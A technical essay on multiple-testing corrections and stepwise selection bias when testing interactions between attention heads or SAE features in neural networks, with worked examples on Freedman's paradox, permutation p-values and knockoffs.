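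None of these procedures can fix p-values that are already wrong. *The Brute-Force Approach to Identifying Predictive Interactions* tests pairs of variables in data on house prices in Ames, Iowa. When the p-values were computed on the same data used to fit the models, almost every interaction was significant, even after a Bonferroni correction. Resampling, which evaluated each fit on held-out data, gave fewer significant interactions, and the corrections removed more of them. Overfitting is a plausible reason for the difference.

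### Pairs that share a component

Whether BH is safe depends on how the tests are related, and tests of pairs are related because they reuse the same runs. The contrast for heads i and j and the contrast for heads i and k both use the run with no heads removed and the run with only head i removed. If every averaged output had an independent error of the same size, these two contrasts would have a correlation of 1/2. Contrasts for two pairs with no head in common would still have a correlation of 1/4, because both use the run with no heads removed.

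Each pair of heads shares a component with 284 of the other 10,295 pairs, or 3%. With 16 features the share is 24%.

Positive correlations of this kind look favourable for BH. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that their condition holds for one-sided comparisons of several treatments with a single control, where all the tests share the control group's error. But interactions usually need two-sided tests, because both redundancy and synergy matter, and in 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli left open how far the guarantee extends to such tests. They also left open all-pairs comparisons of group means, where each mean enters many tests. Their condition fails for these comparisons, although simulations suggested that BH still controlled the FDR.

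In practice all the runs use the same prompts, so the errors are not independent, and their correlations can be negative. A pair of SAE features interacts only on prompts where both are active, and its contrast tends to grow with their activations. A prompt on which feature i is unusually active can therefore enlarge all of feature i's contrasts. If that prompt raises the contrast with j and lowers the contrast with k, the errors of the two estimates move in opposite directions.

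Random on/off patterns reduce the problem. When each feature is on half the time, the pair terms are nearly uncorrelated, and so are their estimated coefficients if the error variance is constant. BH is a reasonable choice for this design, at least if someone will retest the listed pairs. For four-run contrasts on shared prompts, BY is safer for a published claim about the FDR, although its cutoff is about a tenth of BH's in a pool of 10,296 pairs.

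Even when BH is valid, dependence between tests can make the false discovery proportion in a single list far from the FDR, which is an average over searches. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which every null is true and every test returns the same p-value. BH then keeps the FDR at exactly q, but it reports either nothing or everything. If the 143 pairs that contain one head behaved like this, most searches would report none of them and an occasional search would report all 143.

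### The smallest p-value that repeats can give

A p-value from B repeats of the analysis under the null, such as on random networks or shuffled data, is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of repeats that score at least as high as the real analysis. It therefore cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1).

The added 1 in the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1) matters most in large pools. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that under the null the real score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it beats all B repeats with probability 1/(B + 1). When it does, the common shortcut b/B gives a p-value of zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. With 1,000 permutations and no real effects, the shortcut would give about 30 zeros among 30,000 genes and about ten among 10,296 pairs. The exact p-value is slightly below (b +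 1)/(B + 1) if the same permutation can come up twice.

With B repeats, the right formula can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so with too few repeats no pair can pass. A pair can meet the Bonferroni threshold only if 1/(B + 1) is no larger than 0.05/m, where m is the number of pairs. That takes 2,399 repeats for 120 pairs, 205,919 for 10,296 pairs and about 10 billion for 512 million. BH needs fewer repeats if many pairs are real. If 30 of the 10,296 pairs each beat every repeat, they can pass BH with 6,863 repeats and BY with about 67,400. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 random networks, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/101. With 100 networks, BH would report either at least 2,039 of the 10,296 pairs or none.

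The amount of computation depends on what each repeat involves. Refitting a regression to shuffled residuals takes little, so thousands of repeats are feasible. Measuring every pair of heads in a random network takes 10,441 runs per prompt, and a control with shuffled training labels requires training a new network for each repeat.

The researcher can get around the limit by recording only the highest score among the 10,296 pairs in each repeat. A real pair's corrected p-value is then (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of repeats and b is the number whose highest score is at least as large as that pair's score. This already accounts for the size of the pool, so 19 repeats are enough to reach 0.05. It also accounts for dependence, because each repeat keeps the relations between the pairs. The scores must be on a comparable scale, or the noisiest pair will set the threshold for all the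 others. Westfall and Young developed step-by-step resampling methods for the family-wise error rate in 1993, and Ge, Sealfon and Speed (2008) developed one that uses dependence in a similar way to control the FDR.

Another option is to pool the null scores of all pairs. A hundred random networks give more than a million scores, which is enough for the Bonferroni threshold. But pooling assumes that every pair has the same null distribution, which is doubtful for heads in different layers.

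### Making the pool smaller before testing

When fewer candidate pairs are tested, each pair needs less evidence. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a general lesson of the past two decades is that the number of dimensions is rarely the main obstacle if the problem has structure, such as only a few real effects. A researcher who reduces the number of pairs is making an assumption about that structure, and if the assumption is wrong, the test will miss real interactions among the excluded pairs.

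The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to name the pairs in advance. The circuit for indirect object identification has 26 heads, which form 325 pairs. Testing only those raises the Bonferroni threshold from 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The choice of pairs has to come from theory or other data, and the tests give no information about the 9,971 pairs left out.

Researchers can also screen all pairs on one set of prompts and test the best on another. This is always valid if the prompts are independent, because the errors that helped a false pair through the screen do not recur in the test. Whether it finds more real pairs depends on the budget. Suppose that one pair of heads has an interaction of five standard errors when measured on 1,000 prompts, that no other pair interacts, and that the screen keeps the 100 pairs with the largest estimates. The approximate chances of finding the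 real pair are:

| Plan | Passes the screen | Passes the test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 10,296 pairs on 1,000 prompts | no screen | 67% | 67% |
| Screen on 500 prompts, test on the other 500 | 83% | 52% | 43% |
| Screen on 500 prompts, test on 21,000 new ones | 83% | almost 100% | 83% |

Splitting a fixed set of prompts makes it harder to detect an interaction, because the increase in standard error outweighs the benefit of a lower threshold. The last plan uses no more runs of the network than the first, because each prompt needs at most 245 runs after the screen instead of 10,441, which leaves enough runs for many more prompts. New prompts are usually easy to produce for a task with a fixed sentence pattern, so using them is better than splitting the original set. With 21,000 prompts, though, a test against zero can also detect negligible interactions, so the researcher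 should test against a margin instead.

### Testing a pair only if its parts have main effects

The most common way to reduce the number of candidate pairs is to filter them by main effects. Molnar and colleagues, for example, advise considering an interaction only when all of its lower-order parts were significant. If 20 of 144 heads have significant main effects, 190 pairs remain when both heads must be among those 20, and 2,670 remain when at least one must be.

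This advice draws on the marginality principle, also known as the hierarchy principle, which Nelder proposed in 1977. Hao and Zhang (2017), in *A Note on High-Dimensional Linear Regression With Interactions*, explain the reason for it. Take Y = x₁x₂, which has no main-effect terms, and measure x₁ from a different starting point, so that z = x₁ − 1. Then

Y = x₂ + zx₂

and x₂ has acquired a main effect, although nothing but the coding has changed. A regression that includes a pair should therefore also include both of its members.

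That rule governs how a fitted model is written down and does not imply that interacting components have detectable main effects. Hao and Zhang use the term "heredity condition" for the assumption that they do. Strong heredity requires both members of an interacting pair to have main effects, and weak heredity requires at least one to have them. Hao and Zhang argue that a heredity condition has no meaning until the coding of the variables is fixed, because main effects depend on the coding.

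One defence of strong heredity is that exceptions are rare in a mathematical sense, because coefficients with a main effect of exactly zero take up no volume in the space of all possible coefficients. This is weak support for a screen, because a main effect of 0.001 logits is not zero, so it satisfies strong heredity, but it would still fail the screen in most experiments. Training may also favour arrangements such as redundancy, so a network's coefficients are not a random draw from all possible ones.

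When heredity holds, a balanced design helps the screen. If the variables are distributed symmetrically around zero, leaving out the interactions makes the estimated main effects noisier but does not bias them. Coding each feature as +1 or −1, with each on half the time, has the same advantage. In one simulation with 1,000 variables and 200 observations, where every interacting variable also had a main effect, a two-stage method that chose main effects first found exactly the right interactions in 48% of data sets. A version that considered an interaction as soon as both of its variables had entered the fit did so in 90%.

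The screen fails when a pair has no main effects. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each input is on half the time, neither gives any information about the output by itself, although the two together determine it. With the inputs coded as +1 and −1, the function is ½ − ½x₁x₂, which has no main-effect terms.

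For components of a network, the outcome also depends on which main effect the researcher uses. It can be the effect of removing a component from the intact network, or the average effect over all backgrounds, which a surrogate fit estimates. The table compares XOR with two perfectly redundant components:

| | XOR | Redundant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both on | 0 | 1 |
| Output with i removed | 1 | 1 |
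| Output with j removed | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output when i is removed from the intact network | −1 | 0 |
| Average fall over both backgrounds | 0 | ½ |
| Four-run contrast | −2 | −1 |

A screen based on the intact network keeps the XOR pair and discards the redundant one, while a screen based on a surrogate fit does the reverse. The intact-network screen can discard backup attention heads, for example, because removing one from an intact network may change little. Keeping a component if it passes either screen would catch both pairs in the table, but it would miss i and j if they form an XOR pair only when a third component is off and do nothing when it is on, because both kinds of main effect are zero.

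Evidence from ordinary data also counts against a strict hierarchy rule. *The Brute-Force Approach to Identifying Predictive Interactions* fitted the Ames data with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and did not impose hierarchy. The lasso kept 115 of the 1,033 candidate terms, and only three of the 115 were main effects. A procedure that required main effects first would have produced a very different list. This does not show that the other variables had no main effects, because a product of two variables can stand in for them under some codings.

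### Screening and testing on the same data

Researchers often screen and test pairs on the same recordings, then correct only for the pairs that passed the screen. They should correct for every pair they screened. Suppose that none of the 10,296 pairs interacts and the researcher keeps the 100 with the largest estimates. Correcting for 100 tests gives a threshold of 0.0005. About five of the 10,296 pairs will have p-values that low by chance, and the screen will keep all of them because it selects the pairs with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%, although the correction was meant to keep it below 5%.

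Correcting for only the pairs that pass a screen is valid if the screen is independent of the test when the null is true. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, describe two-stage methods for genetic data that first screen out variables using a criterion unrelated to the test statistic. They also show that some combinations of screen and test in the literature can fail to control the false positive rate.

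Ma and colleagues chose 16 features by activation, which meets this condition because it does not favour pairs whose estimates are large by chance. A correction for 120 pairs is therefore appropriate for each set of 16.

Whether a screen on main effects is valid depends on the design. If the main effect of i is measured by removing i while j is present, it is part of the four-run contrast. When the four outputs have independent errors of equal size, the errors in this main effect and the contrast have a correlation of 0.71. Keeping components with large main effects therefore also selects contrasts that are too large by chance, so the researcher needs fresh prompts for the test. If the main effect is instead averaged over runs with j present and with j removed, its error is uncorrelated with the error in the contrast, because the errors they share cancel. In a balanced on/off design with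 normal errors of constant variance, the two estimates are independent, so a researcher can screen on main effects and test pairs with the same recordings, although the screen still misses pairs like XOR.

A softer alternative is to keep every pair but give some of them easier thresholds. With Bonferroni, pair i can have the threshold wᵢα/m instead of α/m if the weights wᵢ average 1. If a researcher gives 1,000 of the 10,296 pairs a weight of 5, the rest get a weight of 0.57. The thresholds are then 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the favoured pairs and 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ for the others, so a strong interaction outside the favoured group can still pass. *Data-driven hypothesis weighting increases detection power in genome-scale multiple testing* (2016) describes a way to learn such weights from the data while controlling the FDR. The weights must come from information that is independent of the p-values under the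 null, such as how often two features are active together. Weights based on the estimated interactions would favour pairs that look strong by chance.

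## How forward and backward selection produce false interactions

Stepwise selection builds a surrogate fit by adding or dropping one term at a time. Every step repeats the mistake of screening all the remaining pairs and testing the best one on the same recordings, usually without correcting for the number of pairs.

### Forward selection on 120 pairs

In the running example of 16 SAE features, Ma and colleagues fitted all 120 pair terms at once. A researcher who wanted a short list could use forward selection instead:

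1. Fit the constant and the 16 main effects to the 256 recorded outputs.
2. Add each of the 120 pair terms to this fit in turn, and compute z, its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error.
3. Keep the pair with the largest |z| if its p-value is below 0.05.
4. Refit, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining pairs.
5. Stop when no remaining pair has a p-value below 0.05.

Suppose that none of the 120 pairs interacts. The network is deterministic, but its features can still interact in groups of three or more, and over random on/off patterns those effects act as noise in the pair estimates. If the estimates are independent and the size of the noise is known, a typical run looks like this:

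| Step | Largest remaining z, ignoring sign | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.006 | add |
| 2 | 2.46 | 0.014 | add |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.022 | add |
| 4 | 2.16 | 0.030 | add |
| 5 | 2.07 | 0.039 | add |
| 6 | 1.98 | 0.047 | add |
| 7 | 1.92 | 0.055 | stop |

The p-value of 0.006 at step 1 is the probability that a single null pair, chosen in advance, reaches 2.76, but the search picks the largest of 120 pairs, which reaches 2.76 with probability one half when all of them are null. The search will almost always add a pair, because at least one of the 120 null pairs has a p-value below 0.05 with probability 0.998. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would report none of the six pairs, because none has a p-value below its threshold, which at q = 0.05 rises from 0.0004 for the smallest p-value to 0.0025 for the sixth.

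The table makes forward selection look better than it is, because it assumes that the size of the noise is known. In practice, the regression estimates the noise from the residuals, the part of the output that the fit does not explain. Each false pair added to the fit explains some noise by chance and shrinks the residuals, so the next pair looks more significant. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, find that this becomes a practical concern when there is more than one candidate variable for every four observations. The running example has 120 candidates for 256 observations, nearly one for every two.

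### AIC and BIC as entry rules

Many researchers replace the p-value with an information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises each extra coefficient. Two common ones are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is also a source of weights for model averaging:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. The search adds a term if it lowers the score, and stops when no remaining term would lower it.

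Selecting terms by AIC or BIC amounts to a significance test with an unfamiliar threshold. Adding a null term raises 2 ln L by approximately z², the square of the term's z-statistic. AIC therefore admits the term if z² exceeds 2, which *Application of Penalized Regression Techniques in Modelling Insulin Sensitivity* equates to a p-value of 0.157. BIC admits it if z² exceeds ln n, which is 5.55 for 256 patterns and corresponds to a p-value of 0.019. The table gives the expected number of false pairs among 120 null pairs. The last column is approximate and assumes that the terms are uncorrelated and that the search re-estimates the noise after every addition.

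| Entry rule | Standard errors needed | Chance that a null pair passes | False pairs, noise known | False pairs, noise re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.41 | 0.157 | 19 | 34 |
| p < 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.050 | 6 | 8 |
| BIC, 256 patterns | 2.35 | 0.019 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Bonferroni | 3.53 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

More data does not reduce false interactions under AIC, because its threshold stays at 1.41 standard errors. BIC's threshold rises with more data, but neither penalty depends on the number of candidate interactions. With 20,000 patterns and all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, BIC would still admit about 17 null pairs.

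Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, attribute the problem to choosing a single best model from a small sample and drawing conclusions only from that model. They note that ranking all possible models with a small-sample version of AIC and keeping the best one gives results similar to stepwise selection, so the problem does not come from adding terms one by one.

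### Inflated coefficients and narrow intervals

Selection also inflates the estimates for pairs that really interact. A pair enters the fit only if its estimate is large, so pairs whose estimates happen to be too large enter more often. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The true and estimated sizes below are in standard errors.

| True size | Chance of passing 1.96 | Average estimate if it passes | Chance of passing 3.53 | Average estimate if it passes |
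|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 6% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.1 | 68% | 4.5 |

A stricter threshold keeps out more false pairs, but it also leads to greater overestimates of the weak real interactions that pass. An interaction whose true size is two standard errors is overestimated by 40% on average if it passes the ordinary threshold, and estimated at about twice its true size if it passes the Bonferroni threshold. Researchers who correct for multiple comparisons therefore still need new data to estimate how large an interaction is.

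Lukacs and colleagues measured the effect in 1,000 simulated data sets of 40 observations. One variable had a true coefficient of 0.05, and the other seven had coefficients of zero. When stepwise selection chose the weak variable, its average estimated coefficient was 0.168, more than three times the true value. With a standard error of about 0.16 and their entry level of 0.15, nearly a quarter of the selected estimates would be negative, even though the true coefficient is positive. For an interaction, this error would mean reporting redundancy where there is weak synergy.

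Selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. If a pair enters only when p < 0.05, its ordinary 95% interval at entry never contains zero, so for a false pair the interval is always wrong. With an entry level of 0.15, two thirds of the false pairs that enter should have p-values between 0.05 and 0.15, and therefore intervals that do contain zero. In a second simulation, with 20 unrelated variables, 40 observations and 10,000 repetitions, Lukacs and colleagues found that the intervals contained zero only 41.9% of the time. Shrinking residuals are a likely reason this figure is below two thirds.

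### Early mistakes

When terms are correlated, an early choice affects later ones. Suppose that the output is the sum of two uncorrelated terms, A and B, and that a third term, C, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each. C then has a correlation of 0.85 with the output, while A and B each have a correlation of 0.71 with it. Forward selection therefore picks C first. It adds A and B later but never removes C. If the researcher reports only the first one or two interactions selected, the list contains C and at most one of the real terms.

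A mixed stepwise procedure reconsiders earlier terms at every step, so it can drop C once A and B are both in the fit. But it can still select substitutes wrongly. *Model selection in Medical Research* simulated a procedure that built models with AIC and then required p < 0.05. The procedure selected an irrelevant variable about 1 time in 20 when that variable was uncorrelated with the real one, and sometimes more than 1 time in 4 when the two were correlated.

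Switching features on and off independently largely prevents this problem, because it leaves only small accidental correlations between terms. In natural activations, however, SAE features for related topics tend to be active on the same prompts, so a regression on recorded activations could select many different correlated terms in place of the right ones.

### Backward elimination

Backward elimination runs in the other direction:

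1. Fit the constant, all 16 main effects and all 120 pair terms.
2. Find the pair term with the smallest |z|.
3. Drop it if its p-value is above 0.05, and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining pair has a p-value below 0.05.

Backward elimination starts from the full fit, which requires more observations than coefficients. The running example meets this requirement, with 256 patterns for 137 coefficients. A fit with all pairs of GPT-2 small's attention heads has 10,441 coefficients, so backward elimination would need more than 10,441 patterns, while forward selection can start with a few hundred.

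Even when the full fit exists, its estimates are noisy. With 256 random patterns and 137 coefficients, accidental correlations between terms make the standard errors about 1.5 times as large as they would be if the terms were exactly uncorrelated. With 160 patterns the factor is about 2.6, which may help explain why Ma and colleagues found that pair terms improved predictions much less reliably with 160 patterns than with 256. A real pair can therefore have a small |z| in the full fit and be among the first terms removed, and plain backward elimination never adds back a term it has removed.

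AIC is a particularly weak filter at this stage. In a least-squares fit with k coefficients, dropping a term raises AIC if

t² > (n − k)(e^(2/n) − 1)

where t is the same ratio as z but uses the noise estimated from that fit. With n = 256 and k = 137, the right-hand side is 0.93. A pair can thus stay in the full fit with a p-value as high as 0.34. The threshold tightens as terms leave, but it doesn't reach the familiar 0.157 while many null terms remain.

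Backward elimination starts from the full fit, so it can keep terms that matter only in combination. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and the output is A − B. Either term alone explains 5% of the variation in the output, but together they explain all of it. Forward selection tests each term alone and may stop before adding either. Backward elimination starts with both, and removing either one makes the fit much worse. With independent on/off patterns, the pair terms are too weakly correlated for backward elimination to keep much of this advantage.

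Backward selection's final list is no more trustworthy than forward selection's. A pair of features with no real interaction that remains at the end was kept over many other pairs, and its p-value is not adjusted for that selection.

### Freedman's paradox

The statistician David Freedman published the classic demonstration in 1983. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, treated the last column as the outcome and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept the variables with p-values below 0.25 and ran a second regression on them with the same 100 rows. The variables were unrelated to the outcome, but the second regression appeared to show a definite relationship. This result is known as Freedman's paradox.

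Freedman ran the simulation 10 times. Alexej (2017) repeated it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* and recorded the averages for each regression. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains, and the F-test assesses all its variables together.

| | All 50 variables | Variables kept after screening |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

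The first regression correctly shows no relationship, since its average p-value of 0.50 is what chance would produce. Its R² is high only because a regression on pure noise explains a share of the variation close to the number of variables divided by the number of observations, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows for the same design. The p-value becomes misleading after the screening because the F-test for the second regression doesn't account for the variables that the screening removed.

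A single run can look much worse. In the replication reported in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (Raftery, 1995), 21 of the 50 variables passed the screen, although only about 12 would pass by chance on average. In the second regression, 14 of the 21 were significant at the 0.05 level and 6 at the 0.01 level, and the overall p-value was 0.00001. The usual diagnostic checks showed nothing wrong. Stepwise regression on the same data kept four variables, all significant at the 0.05 level. Two other common selection criteria that Raftery tried also kept too many variables.

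The running example could go wrong in the same way. After the main effects are fitted, the 256 outputs leave 239 degrees of freedom, and 120 pair terms with no real effect would use up about half of them. The full fit would then appear to explain about half of the variation that the main effects left unexplained. Ma and colleagues avoided this by scoring their fits on 128 patterns they had not used for fitting.

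### Greedy searches inside networks

Several search methods in interpretability work like stepwise regression, though researchers rarely call them that. A greedy search for attention heads removes each head in turn, keeps the removal with the largest effect, and then tests every remaining head together with the ones already removed. Choosing five of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 710 evaluations of the prompt set. The top-k method needs only 144 because it measures each head once and takes the k largest effects, but it ignores interactions.

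In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) show why that omission matters. When they intervened on pairs of heads or MLP layers in GPT-2 small, many joint effects differed from the sum of the separate effects. As an alternative to both searches, they give every component a continuous setting between "untouched" and "fully replaced", adjust all the settings together by gradient descent, and push each towards one end or the other. On one test of gender bias with GPT-2 medium, this method ran 229 times as fast as greedy search and found sets of components that were nearly as influential.

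All three methods look for the set of at most S components with the largest joint effect. The researcher chooses S, so the search doesn't by itself show whether fewer components matter. If the researcher estimates the chosen set's effect from the same prompts used for the search, the estimate also tends to be too large (the winner's curse).

Greedy search can also miss redundant heads. If either of two heads can produce the output alone, a search that starts from the intact network may never select either, because removing just one doesn't change the output. A search that starts with every head removed and restores them one at a time can find one of the two, but restoring the other then adds nothing to the output.

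Orthogonal matching pursuit is closer still to forward selection. The researcher switches off random sets of components and records the output for each set. The algorithm then picks the component whose on/off record correlates most strongly with the part of the output not yet explained, refits all the chosen components together, and repeats. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used it on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one run, 256 random masks each switched off 32 attention heads, and the algorithm stopped after choosing 20 heads for each type of task. Because that number is fixed, the algorithm would return 20 heads even if the data were pure noise.

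Quirke used these runs to check lists of up to five heads that came from ranking single-head effects. The random masks recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in one model and the top-ranked head for digit problems in another, but they didn't recover every five-head list. He also directly measured all 31 non-empty subsets of each five-head list. These measurements are a much better basis for claims about interactions within a list because they don't depend on which terms a regression selected, but they don't cover interactions with heads outside the list.

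ACDC, a 2023 algorithm for finding circuits, resembles backward elimination. It starts with all the connections between components and tests them one at a time, working back from the output. To test a connection, it replaces the signal with one from a corrupted prompt. If the network's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. When two connections are redundant, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other is enough to preserve the output, and then keeps the other. The order of testing therefore determines which one ends up in the circuit.

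None of these searches has a statistical error rate. The ACDC threshold resembles the margin ε in a minimum-effect null, but the algorithm compares it with a point estimate and does not adjust for sampling error or the number of connections tested. Quirke applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to later experiments on directions in the model's activations. He states that the earlier experiments, which moved the activity of selected heads from one prompt to another, lack complete intervals or corrections for multiple tests.

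### A fresh sample

As with screening, the simplest remedy is to test the selected pairs on new recordings. Suppose an AIC search returns 34 pairs. The researcher records new on/off patterns, estimates only those 34 interactions and uses a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/34. The probability of reporting any false pair is then at most 5%, regardless of how the search chose the pairs. The new estimates also avoid the winner's curse, as long as the researcher reports all 34 and not only those that pass the new test.

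New patterns cost one run of the network each, so this remedy is unusually cheap for surrogate fits.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a stage early in training when Pythia models get indirect object identification wrong by preferring the repeated name. They replaced the output of each attention head separately and kept the heads whose replacement helped the correct name, which left 21 of 144 in the official 160M model. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, froze the list and tested it on fresh prompts with new names and sentence templates. Replacing these heads' outputs raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.804. The improvement was smaller in three other models, but the intervals for all four models were above zero.

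A stricter measure, which also compared the correct name with a third name absent from the prompt, gave an interval above zero in only two of the four models. Researchers searching without a fresh sample could easily have missed that weakness. The result applies to the 21 listed heads as a group, so some of them may contribute nothing. A claim about a particular head or pair would need its own test on the held-out prompts.

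### Valid p-values after selection

When new data are not available, a researcher can compute the p-value with the selection taken into account. For the first forward step, with independent estimates and known noise, the calculation is short. The winning pair had to beat the runner-up, so the relevant question is how often a null pair that exceeds the runner-up's |z| also reaches the winner's. In the typical run above, the winner has 2.76 and the runner-up 2.46:

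p = P(|z| > 2.76) / P(|z| > 2.46) = 0.0058 / 0.0139 = 0.42

The naive p-value was 0.006. If the winner had reached 5, its adjusted p-value would have been about 0.00004, so a clear winner remains significant after adjustment.

Adjusting p-values for selection can hide two strong interactions. If the top two pairs are both real and have |z| values of 5.0 and 4.9, the adjusted p-value for the larger is 0.60, because its |z| is only slightly above the runner-up's. Conditioning on the selection discards much of the information in the data, and the loss is greatest when the choice was close.

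*Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loss by adding a controlled amount of random noise to the selection step. The method first fits a sparse additive model, in which the prediction is a sum of smooth curves for a few selected variables. It then tests whether adding the product of two variables would improve that model, and computes a p-value that accounts for the same data having been used to choose the curves. Because of the noise, the selection uses up less of the information in the data and leaves more for the test.

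In their simulated example, naive tests gave invalid results, while both their method and data splitting gave valid ones. Their method's confidence intervals were consistently shorter than those from data splitting because it used all the observations in the final test. The method assumes normal errors, and its p-values account only for the selection of the main effects, so a researcher who tests 120 pairs this way must still correct for 120 tests.

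This adjustment matters less when features are switched on and off independently, because choosing the main effects then hardly biases the tests of pairs. It is more useful when a researcher regresses a network's output on natural activations, where main-effect and pair terms can be strongly correlated.

### Stopping rules and repeated searches

Alpha-investing treats significance as a budget. A researcher might start with 0.05 and test pairs in a fixed order. A failed test at level α reduces the budget by α/(1 − α), and a discovery adds 0.05. With each test at level 0.005, nine failures nearly exhaust the budget, while one discovery adds enough for almost ten more tests. If the p-values remain valid given the earlier results, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5% of one plus the expected number of discoveries.

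The method works well when the researcher can put promising pairs first, but poorly when real pairs come late. If there are no discoveries, spreading the budget over all 120 pairs allows only about 0.0004 for each, the Bonferroni threshold. The order also has to be chosen without using the results, because testing the pair with the largest |z| first, as forward selection does, would make the p-values invalid again.

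Stopping rules based on the false selection rate keep the forward search but estimate how many of its choices are false. If m pairs are available and the search selects S of them at entry level α, a simple estimate of the false share is

(m − S)α / (1 + S)

The numerator is roughly the number of null pairs expected to pass. If the search selects 10 of the 120 pairs at an entry level of 0.05, the estimate is 110 × 0.05 / 11 = 0.5, so about half of the selected pairs are probably false. If it selects 6 pairs at 0.003, the estimate is 0.049, and a researcher aiming for 5% false selections could use that level.

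*Fast FSR Methods for Second-Order Linear Regression Models* (Crews, 2008) adapts such rules to regressions with interactions. Some versions use the hierarchy between main effects and interactions to limit spurious pairs, but they can miss pairs without main effects. Others set separate entry levels for main effects and second-order terms, so that both groups contribute equally to the false selection rate. With a common level of 0.05, the running example would admit 6 false pairs but less than one false main effect, because there are 120 pairs and 16 features. All these rules depend on an estimate of how often null terms enter, and correlations between terms can distort that estimate.

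Stability selection repeats the whole search on random halves of the data and keeps the pairs that it selects most often. If each search selects q of the m pairs on average and a pair must appear in at least a share π of the searches, the expected number of false pairs is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)m)

With q = 5, π = 0.9 and m = 120, the bound is 0.26. It holds if all null pairs are equally likely to enter and the search does at least as well as random guessing.

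Each search in the running example would use only 128 patterns, so weak interactions would often fall short of the 90% requirement. When two pairs are strongly correlated with each other, some searches can select one and some the other, so that neither reaches 90%. Stability across halves of the data also doesn't show that an interaction would reappear if the network were retrained, since every search is run on the same network.

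### Searching for prediction

Stepwise selection is easier to justify when the goal is to predict the network's output. Meisner, Mooney and Rabinowitz (2019) warn in *The curse of dimensionality* that forward selection on many variables overfits and gives misleading p-values, but they consider automated selection appropriate for prediction if researchers fit and evaluate the model on separate samples.

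Leaving out a real interaction whose true size is d standard errors raises the prediction error by d²/n of the noise variance, while estimating its coefficient raises it by 1/n. Including an interaction chosen in advance therefore lowers the error whenever d exceeds 1. A lenient rule like AIC can be reasonable for prediction, because missing a strong interaction raises the error more than including a weak false one.

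With 256 patterns and known noise, the 19 false pairs that AIC admits would increase the unexplained variance by about 27%. But if the main effects explain 95% of the variation in the output, the share that the fit predicts falls only from 95% to about 93.7%. A surrogate fit can therefore predict unseen patterns well even if every interaction in it is false. For the same reason, false pairs can remain in the fit when researchers choose the number of pairs by validation loss, as they often do with the ranking method FAST.

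## Selection methods that control the share of false interactions

Corrections for multiple tests need a valid p-value for each pair of features. Ordinary regression supplies one, but no formula gives the interaction score that a trained network would produce by chance, and estimating it by retraining the network thousands of times usually takes too much compute. Knockoff methods avoid this problem by adding a fake version of each feature and counting how often the fakes score higher than the real features. Replication methods train a second model on separate data and keep the interactions that both models learned.

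### Knockoffs for single features

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced a version of knockoffs that works with any predictive model. It selects single features in three steps:

1. Make a copy of every feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit a model to the originals and copies together, and give every column an importance score, such as the size of its coefficient. A feature's statistic W is its own score minus its copy's score.
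3. Report the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition below and q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate (FDR).

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6. The copy of the first feature must also have a correlation of 0.6 with the second feature, but its correlation with its own original can be lower. If both copies are built the same way, that correlation can be as low as 0.2. If the two features instead have a correlation of 0.9, it can't go below 0.8, so each copy closely resembles its original and the method has little power to tell them apart.

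Shuffling a feature's values is a simpler way to make a copy, but it destroys the feature's correlation with other features. If two features are correlated and only the second affects the outcome, the first still looks informative, so it would tend to score higher than its shuffled copy. A proper copy has the same correlation with the second feature, so it looks just as informative as the first.

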